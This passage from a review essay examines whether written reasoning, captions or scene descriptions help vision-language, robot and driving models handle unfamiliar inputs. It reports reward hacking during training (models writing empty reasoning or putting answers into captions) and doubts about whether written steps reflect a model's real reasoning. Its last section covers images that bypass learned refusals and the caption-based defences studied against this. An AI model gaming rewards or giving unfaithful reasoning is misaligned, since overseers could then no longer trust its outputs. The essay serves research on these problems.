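Models can also learn useful steps without seeing examples of them. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model was rewarded only for correct final answers. It trained on problems needing at most four steps and generalised to problems needing up to 11. This result depends on the training data including enough easy problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly finds that how well models handle unseen combinations of string operations depends on how well the worked examples match the problems used for later reward-based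 training.

Less artificial tasks provide similar evidence. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned models on long written solutions to maths problems and tested them on other subjects, including code and science. Strong models improved broadly, while weaker ones gained little or got worse, even at maths, and tended to write too much. Training on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, improved strong models on several harder benchmarks, sometimes more than training on varied maths problems without written reasoning. This suggests that the models learned a way of working that was not specific to the game. However, the same training weakened the safety behaviour they had learned earlier.

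### Whether the answer uses the steps

Written steps can protect an answer from a spurious cue only if the answer depends on them, and several lines of research have cast doubt on whether it does. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lanham and others, in which models often gave the same final answer after the researchers corrupted or removed some of the models' reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a growing body of work that questions whether the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University, calls the steps "mumblings".

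The letter puzzles show the danger of predicting generalisation from written steps alone. A model wrote a perfect step and then gave an answer that did not follow from it. Someone who checked only the steps would have expected the model to cope with the new combination. The reverse, wrong steps with right answers, is less harmful on these puzzles, but the right answers disappeared once the order of the operations mattered.

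Liang and colleagues' results show that answers sometimes depend on the written steps. Leaving out the record of the current state lowered scores by almost 18 points on seven-step problems, although the original question presumably still listed all the operations. It lowered scores by only about 1 point on three-step problems, so the model could keep track of short problems without a written record. Models seem to depend more on the steps when the work is harder to do internally, which would explain why experiments on easy questions often find little dependence.

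Much of the reasoning models write also appears unnecessary. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) trained two models to reason more briefly about maths, then tested them on other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models wrote less than half as much as before, and their accuracy rose by 3.5 and 4.5 points. The method shortens the reasoning but doesn't remove it, so the remaining steps may still be essential.

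### Words or extra computation

A model that writes 500 words before answering also does far more computation than one that answers at once. If the extra computation is what helps, the words may be unnecessary. Researchers can test this with latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words.

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, argues that language is an inefficient medium for a model's intermediate steps, because many words serve only to make sentences grammatical and the model has to reduce a detailed internal state to one word at a time. Latent steps can keep the detail that words lose, which would help on tasks where writing things down lowers accuracy, such as matching faces.

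Under distribution shift, keeping more detail could hurt, because a latent step, like a soft concept score, can carry spurious cues that words would leave out. Supporters of latent reasoning and of descriptions agree that words discard information, but disagree about whether that is useful.

Few studies have directly compared written and latent reasoning. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models on simple planning tasks with maps. On maps like those in training, the models that wrote out their steps outperformed a recent latent method. The best model, whose steps imitated the standard search algorithm A*, reached 98% accuracy. This result favours written reasoning for this task, but it doesn't show that written reasoning is more robust, because the maps were in-distribution and the systems differed in other ways.

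Other results suggest that the content of the steps matters as well as the computation. When Ludan and colleagues trained GPT-3 with irrelevant explanations, the model still wrote extra text before each answer, but it gained less than a third as much accuracy as it did with relevant ones. In the map experiments, the format of the written steps also affected accuracy on unfamiliar maps. A fuller test would give written and latent versions of one model the same training problems and amount of computation, then compare them on longer problems and on questions with a misleading cue.

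## Describing first while still seeing the input: image questions, robots and cars

A robot that writes "the mushroom is left of the pot" before moving can still use its camera image when it chooses the movement. Systems that caption a picture before answering a question about it, or explain a driving decision before choosing a path, can also still use their original input. If such a system handles unfamiliar inputs better, the cause could be the description itself, the extra supervision from learning to describe, or the extra computation of writing it. Researchers can separate these causes by training a system on descriptions and skipping them in use, by replacing them with meaningless filler, or by editing them to see whether the output changes.

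### Captions before answers

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At first they rewarded it only for correct answers and for writing some reasoning first. The model learned to write short, empty reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. It neglected the picture and answered from patterns in the question. This shortcut differs from that of a bird classifier that relies on the lake, which looks at the wrong part of the picture.

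Their remedy was to make the model write a detailed caption, then its reasoning, then the answer. The total reward is

R = answer reward + format reward + 0.1 × caption reward.

The model's own language component sets the caption reward by trying to answer the question from the caption, without the image. The reward is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It is also instructed to reject any caption that contains reasoning or an answer, since the model could otherwise earn the reward by writing the solution in the caption.

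On easy questions, the caption reward can decide what the model learns despite its small weight of 0.1, because training compares each response with the other seven and divides by their spread. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct, but only two captions contain enough information. Those two responses total 2.1 and the rest total 2.0. After the division, the two score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

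Xia and colleagues tested each part on benchmarks that differed from the training data. They trained one set of models on chart questions and tested it on visual maths (MathVista and MathVision). They trained another on questions about everyday scenes and tested it on two broader benchmarks (MMStar and MMBench).

| Training | MathVista, % | MathVision, % | MMStar, % | MMBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
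| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| Caption, reasoning, then answer | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| The same, with the caption reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Requiring a caption raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and rewarding the caption added about 2 more. Trained on all 272,600 questions, the full method scored 69.4% on MathVista, compared with 61.8% for reinforcement learning without captions.

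The method depends on how training penalizes drift from the original model. With the usual constant penalty, training collapsed, the model produced long, meaningless text, and the lead over the version without captions shrank to 1.9 points on MathVista and 1.1 on MathVision. With a smaller constant penalty, the model wrote its reasoning in the caption section and left the reasoning section empty. Only a penalty that decreased during training gave the results in the table. The same schedule barely helped the version without captions, which reached 59.6% on MathVista and 18.4% on MathVision, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the gain.

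Xia and colleagues did not test a model that learned to write captions but skipped them at test time, or one that wrote filler of the same length, so the gain from the caption format could come from any of the three causes. The further gain from the caption reward is better evidence that the description itself helps, because both versions wrote captions and differed only in whether caption quality was rewarded. In one example, the question was how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The rewarded model copied all the values from the plot into its caption and correctly answered zero, while the model without captions answered one.

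These benchmarks change the subject and format of the questions, but they don't reverse a spurious cue. A detailed caption would still mention the lake behind a duck, so the results provide little evidence about whether captioning first would help on Waterbirds.

### Teaching a model to look

Research from 2026 has tried other ways to stop reinforcement learning from teaching models to ignore the image. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, add a separate training stage before ordinary fine-tuning. In this stage, the model doesn't answer questions at all. It writes the visual evidence needed for each question, and a frozen language model that can't see the image tries to answer from that evidence. The reward is the product of three terms:

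R = s × h × γ.

Here s is 1 if the reader's answer is correct, h is 1 if the reader judges that the evidence does not simply reveal the answer, and γ falls below 1 if the text is repetitive. Because the terms are multiplied, evidence that simply reveals the answer scores zero, even if the reader answers correctly.

Liu and colleagues report that adding this stage before the same fine-tuning consistently improves results, including on out-of-distribution data. They attribute the gains to better use of the image rather than extra practice on the tasks. Because ordinary fine-tuning follows the stage, the benefit seems to come more from what the model learned by describing, as in language-shaped learning, than from a description written when it answers.

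The timing of such training may matter. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) measures how often a model keeps its answer when a change to the video should alter it. Penalising this behaviour early prevented the shortcut from forming, but was much less effective at undoing it once learned. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) similarly finds that a poor starting point encourages shortcuts, and first trains the model on reasoning that a second model has checked against the image.

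Other methods reward the parts of a response separately. *PDCR* (2026) sorts the written steps into those that depend on the image and those that don't, then scales the rewards within each group so that the more numerous reasoning steps don't distort the training signal for the visual ones. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a second model to check intermediate statements about the image. Both methods supply more detailed supervision, which could improve results even if the final answer doesn't depend on the written description.

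### Robots that describe the scene before moving

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot's next action. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one to write a description first. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step and names a simple movement such as "move left". It then writes the position of the robot's gripper in the image and the name and position of each object, and finally outputs the action.

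The researchers generated the training descriptions automatically for 60,000 robot demonstrations. Object detectors located the objects, the robot's records supplied the movements, and a large language model wrote the plans and explanations. The researchers compared the trained model with OpenVLA, the same kind of model trained on the same demonstrations without descriptions, and with a version that wrote only plans and steps.

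Each model controlled a real robot arm in 314 trials. Some tasks resembled the training data, while others involved new objects, new kinds of instruction or spatial relations such as "left" and "middle". The researchers repeated every task from an unfamiliar camera angle. The table gives average success rates, with each task counting equally.

| Tasks and camera angle | No description, % | Plan only, % | Full description, % |
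|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, familiar angle | 77 | 65 | 83 |
| Harder tasks, familiar angle | 30 | 44 | 61 |
| Familiar tasks, new angle | 70 | 62 | 75 |
| Harder tasks, new angle | 14 | 39 | 62 |

The full description added only about 5 points on familiar tasks but 31 to 48 points on the harder ones. A gain in robustness should produce this pattern, since the two models were almost equally good at what they had practised. Over all trials, success rose from 44% to 66% at the familiar angle and from 30% to 64% at the new one. Results for single tasks are unreliable because each had only about 11 trials per angle. On one task, the model without descriptions did much better at the familiar angle, putting a mushroom in a tall cup 80% of the time, compared with 30% for the model with them.

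The comparison does not isolate the effect of the description. The annotations gave the model object names and positions that OpenVLA never received, and the model generated about 350 tokens per action, compared with 7 for OpenVLA. The plan-only version shows that the content matters, but it also generated less text than the full version.

A test with human corrections shows more directly that the robot's actions depended on its written description. On the hardest tasks, where success averaged 32%, a person could interrupt once with advice such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the description to fit the advice, the robot continued from the new text, and success rose by 48 points. Models without written reasoning gained less when the same kind of advice was added to their instructions. The 48-point gain doesn't measure the value of the robot's own descriptions, because the person supplied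 new information.

Such a dependence can also do harm. In one failed trial, the robot labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and reached for it. When Zawalski and colleagues tried a version of the model on a different robot in a simulator, it made more mistakes in its descriptions than it had on real images of that robot, and it did no better than a model without descriptions. The describer failed under the shift from real to simulated images, as critics of bottlenecks would predict.

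### Skipping the description in use

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested directly whether robots need to write descriptions in use or only to have learned from them in training. Their comparison covers all three possible causes of the gain. Two versions of the model wrote no descriptions in use. The first learned to write descriptions before it learned to act. The second, trained with a method called reasoning dropout, learned both together, but some training examples left out the description so that the model could act without it.

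They also trained one model on descriptions and actions as separate tasks side by side, and another that received descriptions as input during training but didn't have to predict them. A final version had filler tokens in place of a description, which gave it more computation but no extra information.

The simulated tests covered 90 tasks, with 4,500 trials for each figure in the table. In the shifted version, the researchers moved the objects beyond their training positions and added irrelevant ones. They then tested the most promising methods on a real robot, with 111 trials each.

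| Training and use | Simulator, ordinary, % | Simulator, shifted, % | Real robot, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions | 82.0 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Descriptions in training and use | 90.8 | 68.2 | 77.5 |
| Dropout, skipped in use | 89.4 | 69.1 | 60.4 |
| Learned before actions, skipped in use | 87.1 | 63.9 | 69.4 |
| Learned side by side, skipped in use | 84.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Supplied as input in training only | 84.1 | 61.3 | – |
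| 100 filler tokens | 79.5 | 54.0 | – |

In the simulator, the model trained with dropout did as well without descriptions as the full system did with them, so extra supervision can explain the whole gain there. Chen and colleagues suggest the 90 tasks were narrow enough for the model to memorise what the descriptions would have contained.

On the real robot, where the tasks were more varied, the full system gained 27 points, learning descriptions first gained 19, and dropout gained 10. The full system's 8-point lead over learning descriptions first could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Its 17-point lead over dropout is less likely to be. Writing the description seemed to help most when the robot had to reach for a named object (ketchup, a wrench or a mallet). The full system succeeded in 67% of those trials, compared with 0% for the version that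 had learned descriptions first and 22% for dropout. In some other tasks with unfamiliar objects, however, the version that had learned descriptions first did better than the full system.

Filler tokens lowered success by about 4 points on average, which is evidence against extra computation being the cause. The test is not conclusive, because the model had only about a billion parameters and filler doesn't let it build on earlier written steps. Giving the model descriptions as input also helped little, as Lampinen and colleagues had found for simulated agents.

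The simulator results also provide little evidence of greater robustness. Descriptions added 8.8 points on ordinary tasks and 9.3 on shifted ones, so the full system's performance fell almost as much under the shift as that of the model without descriptions.

### Cars that explain before choosing a path

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia tested a driving model that writes out its reasoning. The model receives the car's recent motion and images from two front cameras. It writes a short explanation that links something visible to a decision, such as stopping because another car reached the junction first. A separate network then uses the explanation and the model's internal features of the images to produce the car's path for the next six seconds.

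Nvidia's researchers collected 700,000 video segments with explanations of this kind, some written with human help and others generated automatically. They avoided vague remarks such as "be cautious" and excluded causes that would become visible only later in the video. They then trained models on the same segments with explanations, with short labels for the manoeuvre, or with paths alone, and compared the models.

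Each model proposed six paths, and its error is the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest proposal. The table gives this error in metres for the smallest models, which also received the planned route.

| Output before the path | Ordinary test segments, m | Difficult segments, m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Manoeuvre labels | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Explanation | 0.794 | 0.868 |

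Explanations reduced the error by about 5% on the ordinary segments and by 12 to 13% on the difficult ones, which included rare and dangerous situations. Manoeuvre labels alone gave about half of the improvement on difficult segments. A label such as "slow down" describes only the action, so this half can't come from a better description of the scene.

In these tests the model only predicts a path and never has to deal with the results of its own driving, so Nvidia also let the models drive in a simulator, in 75 difficult scenarios. The car left the road in 11% of them with explanations and 17% without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, or from about three scenarios to two, too small a difference to mean anything. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. But when the count included only close encounters that were the car's own fault, the distances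 were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 km, with wide margins of error.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations, and found that a better explanation does not guarantee better driving. The table shows another model's grades for the explanations, how often the explanation matched the path, and the average error of the most likely path.

| Rewards in training | Explanation quality (0–5) | Match with path | Path error, m |
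|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| Explanation quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 |
| Quality and match with path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations made them much better but made the paths slightly worse. The path network could still use the image features directly, so it didn't have to follow the text. In one example, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. Rewarding agreement between the text and the path fixed much of this mismatch, and adding a reward for safety lowered the rate of close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%.

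The model with explanations had extra supervision and did extra computation, and *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't test a version that learned from explanations and then drove without them. The robot results suggest that such a version might keep much of the gain. Some systems already drive without writing explanations, at least some of the time. *Alpamayo-R1*'s review of earlier work describes VLM-AD, which uses a vision-language model only to supervise training, and AdaThinkDrive, a 2025 system that writes its reasoning only when a situation seems to need it. Another reasoning model, Poutine, won a 2025 Waymo driving challenge that emphasised camera-based driving.

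### Restoring refusals learned from text

Safety training can also fail under distribution shift. A language model that has learned from text to refuse harmful requests may stop refusing when a picture accompanies the request. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five models on harmful written requests paired with harmless pictures. Most gave harmless responses only about 20% of the time, but all five came close to 100% without the pictures. The researchers suggest that image features move the model's internal state away from the text on which it learned to refuse.

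Their defence, ECSO, needs no new training. The model first answers normally and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption describing what in the image is relevant to the request, and answers again from the caption without the image. The caption is a strict bottleneck for these requests, while all other answers still use the image.

On a benchmark in which most of the harmful content is in the pictures, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate of harmless responses across eight categories from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its figures for the separate categories average 48.8%, which matches the reported gain of 37.6 points.) Ordinary accuracy barely changed, mainly because the model wrongly classified its answers to harmless questions as harmful less than 5% of the time, so it rarely had to rely on a caption.

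Part of the gain in safety comes from the wording of the second request, which tells the model to answer in a "harmless and ethical way". To test whether removing the image also mattered, Gou and colleagues kept it alongside the caption. The rate of harmless responses to the harmful written requests fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The original rate was about 20%, so most of the improvement came from the caption, the instruction and the second attempt together. Removing the image had a larger effect when the harmful content was in the picture. ECSO involves no training, so extra supervision can't explain these gains.

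A later test gave less favourable results for untrained captioning. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers given after a caption and answers from a separate language model that saw only the caption. The test used two sizes of a recent vision-language model, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The table gives averages over five safety benchmarks, where higher is safer.

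| Model | Direct | Caption first | Caption only | Caption first, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, tuned | 51.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| 2B, base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| 4B, tuned | 57.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| 4B, base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 59.4 |

Without further training, writing a caption first made the tuned models less safe and the base models somewhat safer. The smaller base model looked safer partly because it often described the picture without attempting the task. Captioning first also lowered all four models' average accuracy on ordinary visual questions by 0.2 to 7.2 points, and answering from the caption alone lowered it by 5 to 11 points.

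The results may differ from ECSO's because ECSO converts an image to text only after the model has judged its answer harmful, while Ma and colleagues captioned every image. ECSO also adds an instruction to be safe. The tuned models that Ma and colleagues used were newer and may have learned directly to be cautious about images, which a caption could disrupt.

SafeCap trains the model by rewarding a safe and useful answer, and a detailed caption from which a text-only model reaches the same judgement about safety. Training made caption-first answers safer in all four models, most of all in the larger base model, which gained 19 points with almost no loss of visual accuracy. In the tuned models, though, caption-first answers after training were only about as safe as direct answers before training, or less safe.

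Most of the gain seems to come from supervision of the answers. Removing the answer reward lowered the safety score by 6.5 points, while removing the caption reward lowered it by 2.5. But writing a caption can still help after training. When Ma and colleagues trained the larger base model on another dataset, it scored 55.1 for safety if it wrote a caption first and 46.9 if it answered directly. Both scores come from the same trained model, so extra supervision can't explain the difference. It might come from the extra computation, or from the format, since the model always wrote a caption before answering in training.
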